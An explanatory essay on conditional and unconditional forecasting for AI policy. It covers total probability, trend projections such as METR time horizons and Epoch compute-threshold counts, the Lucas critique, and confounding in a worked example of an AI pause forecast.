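# Conditional and unconditional forecasting for AI policy decisions

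## What separates a conditional forecast from an unconditional one?

An unconditional forecast is a probability or estimate of what will happen, averaged over everything that governments, companies and other actors might do in the meantime. A conditional forecast is a probability or estimate of what will happen given that a stated event occurs or someone takes a stated action. Economists have worked with both kinds for decades, largely to advise on interest rates, and artificial intelligence (AI) policymakers now encounter both too. A government may be considering a limit on compute, meaning the amount of calculation used to train or run AI systems and the chips that supply it. A company may be considering whether to release a model with open weights, which means publishing its learned parameters, after which anyone can run or alter the model and nobody can recall it. Such decisions are based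 partly on forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do and when, so it matters whether those forecasts are conditional or unconditional.

Forecasters do not always know which kind of forecast they are making. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes dates by which AI systems may reach certain abilities. In August 2026, three of its members admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that they had "not been very clear" about whether those dates were for the actual world, in which a government might slow development, or for a world in which development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The group's supplementary materials implied that the forecasters had adjusted for non-technical slowdowns, but they had not thought much about it, and some explicitly assumed the opposite. They chose "as fast as is technically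 feasible" for all their forecasts from then on, because they thought this was more informative than trying to account for the likelihood of various levels of slowdown.

The admission affects how to read dates that had already been published. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid 2028. An official who read mid 2028 as a date for the actual world would have assumed that it already accounted for possible slowdowns, while one who read it as a date for the fastest feasible world would have wanted to add them. Neither could have determined from the published material which reading was correct.

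A condition can also get lost after a forecaster has stated it. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher", an AI for which a company would give up even the best human research team, would likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The update's full title omits this assumption, and so does a remark by Kokotajlo, one of its authors, that Mother Jones reprinted for a general readership in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026): "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". The magazine's readers therefore saw a conditional forecast presented as an unconditional one. The forecasters hope that their condition will fail. Lifland, quoted in the newsletter essay *Quickly, There's No Time*, calls it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially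 slow frontier development if the 2027 date is right.

### The averaging formula

The law of total probability connects the two kinds of forecast. Let Y be the outcome, and let a run over a list of possible actions of which exactly one will happen. Then

P(Y) = Σₐ P(a) × P(Y | a)

where P(Y | a) is the probability of Y given a. The unconditional forecast on the left is an average of the conditional forecasts on the right, each weighted by the probability of its action.

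In a hypothetical case, an AI milestone has a 50% chance of arriving by some date if nobody slows development down, and a 20% chance if somebody does. These are conditional forecasts. If the chance of a slowdown is 30%, the unconditional forecast is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 20% = 35% + 6% = 41%. Once the actors have decided whether to slow development, the unconditional forecast changes from 41% to either 50% or 20%.

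The same 41% could have come from quite different beliefs. The average would also be 41% if the chance of the milestone were 41% with or without a slowdown, or if a slowdown raised the chance from 35% to 55%. A government that has only the average cannot tell whether a slowdown would delay the milestone, hasten it or have no effect. FutureSearch, a forecasting service, says in its documentation, *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, that an unconditional forecast is generally a blend of the branches and tells a reader less than they do. That seems right for whoever controls the slowdown. But a city planning its schools, with no say in the matter, still needs the 41% because it has to prepare for a choice that others will make.

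People who agree on every conditional forecast can also reach different unconditional ones. Suppose two forecasters both put the risk at 50% without a slowdown and 20% with one, but one thinks the chance of a slowdown is 10% and the other thinks it is 60%. Their unconditional forecasts are 47% and 32%, and they could argue at length about AI progress before finding that they disagree only about how likely a slowdown is. The essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that this partly explains why forecasts of AI risk vary so widely. Some people assume, without saying so, that companies will invest heavily in safety or that governments will regulate strictly, and others do not. A reader's comment below the essay adds that many nominally unconditional forecasts are best read as forecasts of a "default trajectory". Both suggestions are plausible, though the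 essay has no data on how much of the variation they explain. The disagreement over 2027 may be a small example. *Quickly, There’s No Time* puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in that year somewhat below 50%, explicitly disagreeing with the AI Futures Project. It states no condition for that figure, but elsewhere it notes that timelines lengthen if laboratories or governments act to pace development. Some of the gap could therefore be an allowance for a slowdown, which the AI Futures Project deliberately left out.

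The essay *forecasting the way i think about it*, by a forecaster at the Forecasting Research Institute, describes doing the average by hand. The forecaster imagines several kinds of world, judges how likely each one is and how likely the outcome is within it, and then combines the judgements. The essay also warns against the common mistake of imagining only the most likely world and reporting the probability that holds there. In the invented case, the most likely world has no slowdown, and a forecaster who considered only that world would answer 50% instead of the correct 41%.

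Estimating an outcome's probability with and without a related event can change a forecaster's overall estimate. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025) gives the example of an expert who first puts an outcome at about 10%. She then estimates how likely a related event is, and how likely the outcome is with and without that event, and these estimates combine to 13%. Molly infers from the mismatch that the event probably matters to the outcome, since thinking about it changed the expert's estimate.

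### Effects, trends and scenarios

An effect forecast is a forecast of the difference an action makes. It compares the world in which someone takes the action with the same world in which nobody does. In the invented case, we can conclude that a slowdown cuts the chance of the milestone by 30 percentage points, from 50% to 20%, only if the worlds with a slowdown resemble the worlds without one in every other respect that affects the milestone. They may well not, because whatever provokes a slowdown may also affect the milestone.

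A trend projection carries a past rate of change forward, usually on the unstated assumption that policy and behaviour stay as they were. The AI Futures Project's August update contains a simple example based on Kokotajlo's median estimates. He estimates that AI assistance now doubles the speed of software engineers at the leading companies, that the excess of this speed-up over 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028. Other projections start from the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. These calculations have no term for P(a), so their results are forecasts of the actual world only if nobody is likely to disturb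 the trend.

A scenario describes one course of events and need not come with a probability. *AI 2027* is an example. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by a member of the team behind the scenario, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved to 2028 by the time of publication. The team kept the story in 2027 because that was still his most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Other members had later medians, and the post suggests reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. Citing the scenario as the team's central forecast therefore misrepresents what most of them believed.

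Usage differs in other fields. Economists often call a conditional forecast a "scenario analysis", and demographers have long published population scenarios without probabilities. In *Conditional Probabilistic Population Forecasting*, Sanderson, Scherbov and colleagues (2004) argued that policy-makers who ask "what if" questions under uncertainty also need probabilities. They showed how to compute a distribution of outcomes within each scenario.

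### Events and actions as conditions

Some conditions are events that nobody in particular can bring about. Suppose someone asks a superforecaster, a generalist forecaster with a record of high accuracy in earlier tournaments, when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The superforecaster thinks it may not arrive this century, so they give an 80% chance that it arrives before 2100 and a median date of 2050 if it does. Their unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is then half of 80%, or 40%, so their unconditional median is later than 2050. The condition makes the question about the date answerable, but it isn't an option that a government can choose.

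Other conditions are actions open to a decision-maker, and these have a different place in the decision. A bank that is considering a loan is a simple case. The chance of repayment falls if the borrower loses their job, and *3.6 Conditioning on the past and future*, a teaching text on probability, uses this to show why a lender conditions on future events. The bank cannot choose whether the borrower keeps the job, so it has to weight that event by its probability. It can choose whether to lend, and it has no use for a probability that it will do so. In symbols, for each action a the decision-maker wants

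P(Y | a) = Σₑ P(e | a) × P(Y | a, e)

where e runs over the events that remain outside its control. The 20% in the invented case might itself be an average of this sort. If a rival country joins the slowdown the milestone has a 10% chance, if the rival does not join it has 30%, and the two are equally likely. Whether something counts as an event or an action depends on who is asking, since the rival's decision is an action for the rival.

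"As fast as is technically feasible" fits neither description neatly. No single actor can bring it about, because it requires a great many actors not to interfere. For a government, it is close to the branch in which the government does nothing. The AI Futures Project's dates therefore correspond to the 50% in the invented case. A government considering a slowdown still lacks the equivalent of the 20%, although the August update changed the group's model so that it can be used to estimate the effect of policies that reduce compute.

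### Forecasts for a stated path of interest rates

Caspi and Ginker (2026) report in *What Drives the Scenario?*, a Bank of Israel paper, that central banks now regularly publish conditional forecasts, which project some economic variables for assumed future paths of others. The banks use these forecasts both to inform decisions and to shape the public's expectations. The typical question, as Waggoner and Zha (1998) put it in *Conditional Forecasts in Dynamic Multivariate Models*, is how forecasts for the rest of the economy change if the federal funds rate, the short-term interest rate that the US central bank steers, follows different paths over the next two or three years.

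Waggoner and Zha distinguish the two using a vector autoregression, a set of equations in which each variable depends on the past values of all the variables and on random shocks. A forecast from such a model combines the course the variables would take without further shocks and the accumulated effect of future shocks. An unconditional forecast lets those shocks take any values, while a conditional forecast keeps only the combinations that produce a stated path for a variable. The path may be exact, such as a rate of 5% throughout next year, which Waggoner and Zha call a hard condition, or it may be a range, which they call a soft condition. Infinitely many combinations of shocks satisfy a hard condition. Earlier work computed only the most likely combination and reported a single forecast path. Waggoner and Zha simulate the whole distribution, which also shows policy-makers how uncertain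 the forecast is once the rate is fixed. They caution that the forecast can be misleading if a hard condition is far from what later happens.

Caspi and Ginker work through an example with US data from 1986 to 2015. They assume that the extra interest companies pay over government bonds rises by about two percentage points, and that the oil price climbs to about 60% above the model's unconditional forecast. The resulting change in forecast inflation comes mainly from the early quarters of the assumed rise in companies' borrowing costs, and much less from oil. They interpret the result as the most likely joint course of all the variables given the assumed paths, which is a weaker claim than that the assumed paths would cause the change. The calculation has to be read as inference rather than cause and effect, because a value assumed for a late quarter also changes the forecast for earlier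 quarters.

To make a causal claim, an economist has to add assumptions about what causes what. Waggoner and Zha prove that models which fit the data equally well and differ only in those assumptions give the same forecast for a stated path of the interest rate. But they give different forecasts for a stated policy shock, meaning a move by the central bank that was not a response to the rest of the economy.

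AI forecasters also have more trouble than central banks in checking whether a condition was met. Anyone can check afterwards whether the federal funds rate followed a numerical path, but deciding whether a "substantial deliberate slowdown" has occurred takes judgement. The AI Futures Project's November wording is also not quite the same condition as its August wording. If investment collapsed, development would arguably no longer be going as fast as was technically feasible, even though nobody had deliberately slowed it.

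### Whether all forecasting is conditional

Some writers on probability would reject the label "unconditional". *Chain Of Argument. Ithaca Teaching Journal, Day 3*, a post on a statistics blog, argues that no statement or event has a probability except on some evidence. The forecasting textbook chapter *1.7 The statistical forecasting perspective* uses the same idea in its notation, writing every forecast as a distribution given I, which stands for all the information observed so far. On this view, the 41% in the invented case was conditional because it rested on what the forecaster knew about chips, laboratories and governments. Someone with other evidence could reasonably have arrived at a different number.

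The argument seems correct, and the averaging formula survives it. With the evidence written in, the formula becomes

P(Y | I) = Σₐ P(a | I) × P(Y | a, I)

and I appears in every term. The evidence is something the forecaster already has, whereas a is something still open that the forecaster supposes for the sake of the question. "Unconditional" can then keep a modest meaning: the forecaster has supposed nothing about the future beyond what the evidence supports. Waggoner and Zha's mathematics treats it in just this way, with the unconditional forecast as the special case of a conditional one in which the condition rules nothing out.

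Two practical differences remain. Somebody may be able to choose *a*, but nobody can choose the evidence. Also, anyone can check an unconditional forecast once its date has passed, while a conditional forecast can be checked only if its condition came true. If governments imposed a substantial slowdown early in 2027 and no Superhuman AI Researcher appeared that year, the AI Futures Project's November forecast would be neither right nor wrong, because its condition would not have been met.

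When forecasters have not said which kind of forecast they made, or are not sure, you can find out by asking whether their number would change if a slowdown became more likely. In the invented case, if the chance of a slowdown rises from 30% to 60% and everything else stays the same, the unconditional forecast drops from 41% to 32%, while the forecast conditional on no slowdown stays at 50%.

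## When is a trend projection enough for an AI policy decision?

A city planning its schools cannot change the pace of AI, so it doesn't need to forecast how any policy would affect that pace. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) make the general point in *Prediction Policy Problems*, arguing that economists had concentrated on cause and effect and neglected decisions that need only a prediction. In their example, a policymaker who faces a drought and is considering a rain dance needs to know whether rain dances cause rain, while another who sees clouds and is considering an umbrella needs to know only how likely rain is.

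In their notation X₀ is the action, Y is the outcome and π is the payoff, which depends on both. The value of a little more of the action is

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term is the action's direct value. This depends on the level of Y, so the policymaker has to predict Y. An umbrella, for example, is worth more in heavy rain. The second term is the value of the action's effect on Y, which requires a causal estimate. This term is zero for an umbrella because an umbrella has no effect on rain. A rain dance has no direct value, so its first term is zero and any value it has comes from the rain it brings. Most actions have both kinds of value.

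Kleinberg and colleagues give a real example from Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, of a decision that needs only a prediction, like whether to carry an umbrella. Replacing a hip or knee is painful and the benefits come over years, so the surgery is futile for a patient who will soon die of something else. About 4% of patients died between one and twelve months after surgery, but 24% did among the tenth that a statistical model had ranked as riskiest. Medicare could use such a ranking without knowing what causes any patient's death. The researchers had to exclude deaths in the first month, because the surgery itself might have caused them.

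### Two decision rules

For a choice between acting and not acting, the same idea reduces to arithmetic. Let c be the cost of acting. Let q₀ be the probability of some harmful event if the decision-maker does nothing and q₁ the probability if they act, and let L₀ and L₁ be the losses the event would then cause. Acting pays when

q₀L₀ − q₁L₁ > c

In an umbrella decision, the action doesn't change the event's probability, so q₀ and q₁ both equal p and the rule becomes p × (L₀ − L₁) > c. Suppose a precaution costs 2 and saves 10 if the event occurs. It is worth taking when 10p > 2, or p is above 20%. At 30% it saves 3 on average, which is more than it costs, but at 10% it saves only 1.

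In a rain-dance decision, the action doesn't change the loss, so L₀ and L₁ both equal L and the rule becomes (q₀ − q₁) × L > c. The rule now depends only on how much the action lowers the probability, not on how high the probability is. If the loss is 10 and the action costs 2, the action has to lower the probability by more than 20 percentage points.

Suppose a government is considering a cap on compute with this cost and this loss, and a forecaster puts the unconditional probability of the harm at about 5%. The probability may be this low because the forecaster expects a cap, so it doesn't show that a cap is unnecessary. For example, the forecaster may be 95% sure that the government will impose a cap, and may put the harm at 60% without it and 2% with it, which gives 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 2% = 4.9%. If those conditional probabilities reflect what the cap would cause, the cap is worth 5.8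 and costs 2. Another forecaster might reach 4.9% by believing that the cap makes no difference, in which case it is worth nothing. One can construct such a pair of forecasters for any probability strictly between 0 and 100%, so within that range the government can't decide whether to cap compute from P(Y) alone.

A trend projection that assumes no cap is more useful than the average because it can show that the problem is too small to justify a costly policy, though it can't show that the policy is worth adopting. It estimates q₀, which is the most that a cap could reduce the probability, since the probability can't fall below zero. If q₀ is below 20%, the cap in this example isn't worth its cost, however well it works. If q₀ is above 20%, the government still has to estimate q₁ to decide whether the cap is worthwhile.

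Governments already use projections in roughly this way. *Forecasting and Policy Making* (Wieland and Wolters, 2012) describes the US debate over the 2009 fiscal stimulus. In January 2009, the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares forecasts for Congress, projected that output would fall by 2.2% that year and grow by 1.5% in 2010, assuming no change in tax and spending laws. Wieland and Wolters note that such forecasts serve as a benchmark for debate rather than as the best prediction of what will happen. The projection showed that the economy was in trouble but could not show what a stimulus would achieve, and economists disagreed widely about that. Two advisers to President Obama predicted that the plan would raise output 3.6% above the baseline within two years, while a later study using different models estimated a gain about a sixth as large.

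Comparing the office's forecasts from before and after the law passed would not show the law's effect either. The March forecast included the stimulus but projected a larger fall in 2009 output, 3.0%, than the January forecast did, because worse economic data had arrived in the meantime.

### Which AI decisions are which

A hospital that strengthens its computer security because AI may soon help more attackers is like someone carrying an umbrella, because its upgrade will not slow AI progress. But the upgrade will make a successful break-in less likely, so the classification works only if Y is the arrival of capable attackers and the protection counts towards the saving of 10. The upgrade's causal effect is then part of the payoff, which Kleinberg and colleagues assume is known. In practice, a hospital manager would have to estimate that effect, though this may be easier than it would be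 for a minister to estimate what a cap will do.

A trend projection can also be enough for planning evaluation capacity. A public body that tests AI models has to recruit people and build tests before the models arrive, so it needs to know when they will come and how many there will be. A projection usually isn't enough to decide what a law should contain, but it is mostly enough to decide the law's timing if the legislature has already settled what the law should do and wants it in force before some ability appears.

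Caps on compute, rules on exporting chips and limits on releasing models are, like a rain dance, meant to change what happens. Governments adopt them to change what companies or rival states can build or use, and a measure that changed nothing would impose burdens with no benefit. Some decisions both prepare for events and change them. An AI company that secures its model's parameters is preparing for theft attempts that may happen whatever it does, but it also affects how fast its rivals advance.

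A trend projection is not quite the right forecast even for an umbrella decision, because it assumes that nobody will disturb the trend. The hospital needs a probability that accounts for the chance that some other body will impose a cap. The difference often won't affect the decision, but it does when the threshold for acting lies between the two probabilities. In the earlier invented case, the milestone had a 50% chance without a slowdown and a 41% chance overall, so a precaution worth taking above 20% is justified either way.

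### The time-horizon trend

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, maintains the best-known series on time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon at a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth might have sped up since 2024.

Suppose a testing body wants specialist staff in place before AI systems can complete half of the software tasks that take a person a 40-hour week. Starting from a horizon of 16 hours, reaching 40 hours takes log₂(40/16), or about 1.3, doublings. That would take about nine months at the seven-month doubling time, or about five months if the doubling time were four months. The calculation doesn't depend on what the testing body does, so this is a proper use of the trend.

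The human task times behind METR's horizons are uncertain, but because the trend is exponential, this has only a modest effect on projected dates. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting for this uncertainty might lower the 50% horizons of the leading models by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. If horizons double every seven months, a 30% reduction would put AI systems about three and a half months behind the measured trend, and a 60% reduction would put them about nine months behind. A body that needs a year to train its staff can tolerate the first error, and may be able to tolerate the second by starting early.

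The choice of task matters far more. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or three to four years at the seven-month pace. An official who uses the software trend to predict when office work will be automated could be wrong by that much. Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most paid work, because they come with complete instructions and a program can score the result.

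The trend is also hard to measure at long time horizons. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The task suite has too few long tasks to show whether the trend continues beyond that point. The tracker's list also had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR sees no sign of a slowdown in the data it has, but a curve that will later level off looks much like an exponential in its early part.

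The trend cannot show what a cap on compute would do, because it relates time horizons only to calendar dates. A government could know next year's horizon exactly and still not know how a cap would change it. *AI in 2030*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, projects that training compute, investment and other inputs will keep growing until 2030, and names tight regulation among the most credible reasons why they might not. A minister deciding whether to impose such regulation cannot treat it as an outside risk to the forecast.

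Umbrella decisions also need a forecast of the right quantity. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, most of them with some experience in AI, had predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. The median answer was close on several benchmarks. On the mathematics test FrontierMath, for example, it was 40% and the actual result was 40.7%. But the respondents expected a score of 62% on a test of cybersecurity skills, and the best system reached 82%. They also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenues of $16 billion, about half of the actual $30.4 billion. If the hospital had relied on the cybersecurity forecast, it would have prepared for weaker attackers than it was going to face.

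### Counting models above a threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that chips perform. Developers of such models have extra duties, so a regulator has good reason to ask how many of these models there will be. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects counts of this kind. An official at the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology helped with the work.

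Epoch AI first estimates the compute used in each year's largest training run by multiplying the expected spending on hardware by the calculations per second that a dollar buys and by the length of the run. It then assumes that the compute of other models, relative to the largest, will be distributed much as it was between 2010 and 2024, with an adjustment for how many cluster near the top. Finally, it draws the expected number of models from that distribution and counts those above a given compute threshold. In the median scenario, about 30 notable models have passed 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold, by the start of 2027, and more than 200 have by 2030.

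Two other scenarios assume different spending, total numbers of models and numbers of models near the top, and give about 10 and 80 models by 2027. A regulator that hired for 30 could end up with three times the staff it needed, or with little more than a third of them. The definitions also matter, because Epoch AI counts only models notable enough for its database and treats several versions built on one training run as a single model, whereas a regulator might have to examine each version.

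These are still umbrella questions, and the projection is a reasonable basis for answering them. It is much less useful for deciding where to set the threshold because, as Epoch AI states, it does not account for regulation changing the number of models above the line. In 2025 the law firm Pinsent Masons suggested that the EU might raise its threshold to exempt some of the many models it covers, or lower it because the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown how developers might manage with less compute. A count of models is relevant to the first reason but not to the second, which concerns what a given amount of compute can achieve.

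### When developers change their methods

The second reason became more pressing in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. OpenAI had historically used about 100 times more training compute for each whole-numbered generation of GPT than for the one before. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations for its main phase of training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that it probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier the same year. That conclusion relies on estimates because OpenAI has not published the figures.

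In pre-training, a model learns from a very large body of data, and in post-training, the developer refines it for particular uses. Developers used to use about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Around September 2024, they gained new post-training methods that teach a model to reason at length before it answers. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods could match earlier performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a developer could match a model that would have cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and had no time to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, so it applied them to a smaller one.

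Epoch AI expected growth in training compute to return to its earlier rate, because post-training could not keep expanding so quickly for much more than a year without becoming a large expense itself. But while the compute behind the largest models had been growing about fivefold a year, most of the best-performing models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's compute. A forecast of how many models will pass a compute threshold could therefore be accurate even if some of the most capable models fall below it.

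No law caused that change of method, but a compute cap would give developers another reason to make similar changes, so the past relation between compute and ability may fail just when a government wants to use it. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who set it out in 1976. Economists at the time used a relation between inflation and unemployment, estimated from past data, to calculate how much unemployment a government could avoid by accepting more inflation. Lucas objected that the relation came from decisions that firms and workers based partly on the policy they expected. If the government changed its policy, their expectations and decisions would change, and so would the relation.

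Suppose that in past data a model's score on some test rises by one point with each tenfold increase in training compute. The trend implies that a cap holding training runs to a tenth of their expected size would lower the score by one point. But those data come from a period when developers could buy more chips, and a developer who can't will put more effort into efficiency. If that extra effort lets the developer reach the same score with a third of the compute, the cap in effect reduces compute by a factor of 3.3, and the score falls by log₁₀(3.3), or about half a point. This calculation should include only savings that the cap causes, because methods the developer would have found anyway raise the score with or without the cap. The score could also fall by more than one point if a developer with less compute runs fewer experiments and finds fewer efficient methods.

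The critique implies that an estimated relation may shift, but not by how much. Economists responded by building models in which firms and households can change their decisions when the policy changes. The study that found a much smaller effect of the 2009 stimulus used such models. The critique matters less for umbrella decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that these require only an accurate prediction, whether or not the model's coefficients measure causes, and a relation fitted under the present policy can predict well for as long as that policy lasts.

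There appears to be no documented case of a developer adjusting a training run to stay below a legal threshold. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper from the language model developer Cohere, warns that thresholds could give developers an incentive to game them. However, Cohere has an interest in the rules, and its warning is not evidence that any developer has done so.

The lack of a known case of avoidance is weak evidence that there are none, because outsiders would struggle to see one. The obvious sign would be a cluster of models just under 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI's list of models above that line, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 entries. Epoch identified 22 more that it believed were below the line but could not confidently rule out. When developers publish too little to calculate compute directly, Epoch often infers it from test scores, and in checks against known cases those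 estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could make a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the line, appear to have used anywhere from about 4 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁵. A fall in a company's training compute would not prove avoidance either, since OpenAI apparently had sufficient commercial and technical reasons to use less for GPT-5.

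## Why can the risk given a policy differ from the policy's effect?

A government considering a pause on training the most advanced AI models needs to know how much the pause would lower the risk. The obvious method is to ask a forecaster for the risk with and without a pause, and subtract. In FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* (2026), an employee of the company took the role of a senior policymaker deciding whether to back a pause, and asked Claude Opus 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, for these two conditional forecasts.

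Claude Opus 5 estimated the chance of an AI disaster, defined as an event caused primarily by AI that does more than $1 billion of damage. It put the chance at about 62% if the US legislated a pause on frontier training before the end of 2026 and about 8% if it did not. A policymaker who took the difference as the effect of a pause would conclude that pausing makes a disaster almost eight times as likely.

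Claude Opus 5 gave quite different reasons for its numbers. It put the chance of a pause passing at only 1.5%, because the president and the Republican majority in Congress favoured fast AI development. According to its explanation, they would reverse their position within weeks only if "something snapped the political system hard enough", and a shock of that size would also make a disaster more likely. The shock is a confounder, meaning that it makes both the policy and the outcome more likely, so they go together without one causing the other. FutureSearch considers the 62% well reasoned and thinks the problem lies in the question.

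This is one answer from one model, but human experts have imagined a pause arriving in the same way. At a 2023 workshop that the forecasting platform Metaculus ran with the Future of Life Institute, experts and forecasters wrote a story about how governments might agree on a pause. In the story, terrorists use an AI model to blackmail politicians in several countries. Resignations, suicides and an assassination follow, and the press coverage pushes governments towards a pause. Anyone with that story in mind would give a high risk of disaster in worlds with a pause. The blackmail itself might do a billion dollars of damage, in which case the disaster would have caused the pause. FutureSearch's wording of the outcome does not exclude disasters that cause the pause.

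### Seeing and doing

Statisticians write P(Y | a) for the probability of Y given that a happens, and P(Y | do(a)) for the probability of Y if someone makes a happen. *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (Galles and Pearl, 2013) illustrates the difference with a garden sprinkler. If you see that the sprinkler is on, you can infer that the season is dry and that it probably hasn't rained, but if you turn it on yourself, you learn nothing about the season.

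Galles and Pearl draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. One arrow runs from the season to the sprinkler, because the season normally determines whether the sprinkler is on. To find the effect of turning the sprinkler on, they delete the arrow into it, set it to "on" and leave the rest of the diagram unchanged.

The same distinction matters in medicine. People with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, according to the essay *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025). But they are also thinner, richer and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest taking vitamin D reduces the risk of death slightly at most.

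For a policy a and a confounder whose possible states are s, the two probabilities are

P(Y | a) = Σₛ P(s | a) × P(Y | a, s)

P(Y | do(a)) = Σₛ P(s) × P(Y | a, s)

The second equation, the adjustment formula, differs from the first only in its weights. The first equation weights each state by P(s | a), which is how common the state is in worlds where the government adopts the policy. The adjustment formula instead uses P(s), how common the state is in all worlds, because imposing a pause does not change whether a shock came before it. An effect forecast is P(Y | do(a)) − P(Y | do(not a)).

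The formula is correct only if s covers every common cause of the policy and the outcome. Economists and statisticians call a route that links the two through a common cause a back-door path. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) explains that once s blocks all such paths, the probability of the outcome among cases with the same s is the same whether we observe the policy or impose it.

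Nobody can calculate a policy's effect from the probabilities of the policy and the outcome alone. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) states this result in general form. For example, a forecaster who believed that Congress passes pauses at random, and that pauses provoke disasters, could also answer 62% and 8%. That forecaster would think a pause extremely harmful, while Claude Opus 5 gave the same numbers for a reason unrelated to harm from the pause.

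### An invented case

Suppose there is a 2% chance of a shock, such as a narrowly averted attack, before Congress decides whether to pass a pause. The shock does not itself count as a disaster. Congress passes a pause 50% of the time after a shock and 0.5% of the time otherwise. The pause lowers the risk of disaster from 90% to 85% if there has been a shock, and from 6% to 4% if there has not.

Out of 100,000 such worlds, 2,000 have a shock and 98,000 do not. They divide as follows.

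| Situation | Worlds | Risk of disaster | Disasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock, pause | 1,000 | 85% | 850 |
| Shock, no pause | 1,000 | 90% | 900 |
| No shock, pause | 490 | 4% | about 20 |
| No shock, no pause | 97,510 | 6% | about 5,851 |

Congress passes a pause in 1,490 worlds, or about 1.5% of them, and about 870 of those have a disaster. The risk given a pause is therefore 870/1,490, or about 58%. Among the 98,510 worlds without a pause, about 6,751 have a disaster, so the risk given no pause is about 7%. These two risks are close to Claude Opus 5's answers, and the difference between them suggests that a pause adds more than 50 percentage points of risk.

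To find the effect, impose the pause in all 100,000 worlds. The 2,000 worlds with a shock then have 1,700 disasters and the other 98,000 have 3,920, which makes 5,620 in total, or 5.6%. If Congress never passes a pause, the corresponding figures are 1,800 and 5,880, which make 7,680, or 7.7%. In the notation of the adjustment formula,

P(disaster | do(pause)) = 0.02 × 85% + 0.98 × 4% = 5.6%

P(disaster | do(no pause)) = 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 6% = 7.7%

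The pause lowers the risk by about 2 percentage points. The conditional forecasts were correct, but they were for very different groups of worlds. A shock came first in 67% of the worlds with a pause and only 1% of the worlds without one.

The distortion is this large because Congress so rarely passes a pause without a shock. If it passed one in 5% of worlds without a shock instead of 0.5%, only 17% of pauses would follow a shock, and the risk given a pause would drop from 58% to about 18%. If Congress were equally likely to pass a pause with or without a shock, the risk given a pause would be 5.6%, the same as the risk from imposing one. So conditional forecasts often mislead most about drastic policies that a government would adopt only in an emergency.

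A government usually knows whether a shock has happened when it decides, so it needs the figures for its own situation. In calm times a pause lowers the risk from 6% to 4%, and after a shock it lowers the risk from 90% to 85%. The fall from 7.7% to 5.6% is the right figure for someone who must commit to a policy before finding out whether there is a shock.

### Remedies from statistics

The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight described this problem in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), an essay about markets where people bet on future events and the prices serve as probabilities. One example was a real market, played for internet points, on whether anyone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat in 2022. Its prices implied an 18% chance if NATO declared a no-fly zone over any part of Ukraine and 5.4% if it did not. Dynomight thought the most likely explanation was that a no-fly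 zone would lead to fighting between NATO and Russian aircraft. But a declaration would also reveal that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had thought, and aggressive leaders might take other dangerous steps, such as sending tanks.

The outcome can also cause the policy. In another of Dynomight's examples, a treaty to cut carbon emissions has no effect, but voters demand it when rising emissions frighten them. Emissions would then be more likely to have risen in worlds with the treaty, even though the treaty did not cause the rise.

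Dynomight describes several remedies, mostly drawn from statistical methods for observational data. The easiest is to think carefully about the causal structure and accept the conditional forecasts if the policy and the outcome have no common cause and the outcome cannot cause the policy. But if the analyst has missed a confounder, the answer is meaningless, and the error cannot be detected from the forecasts alone.

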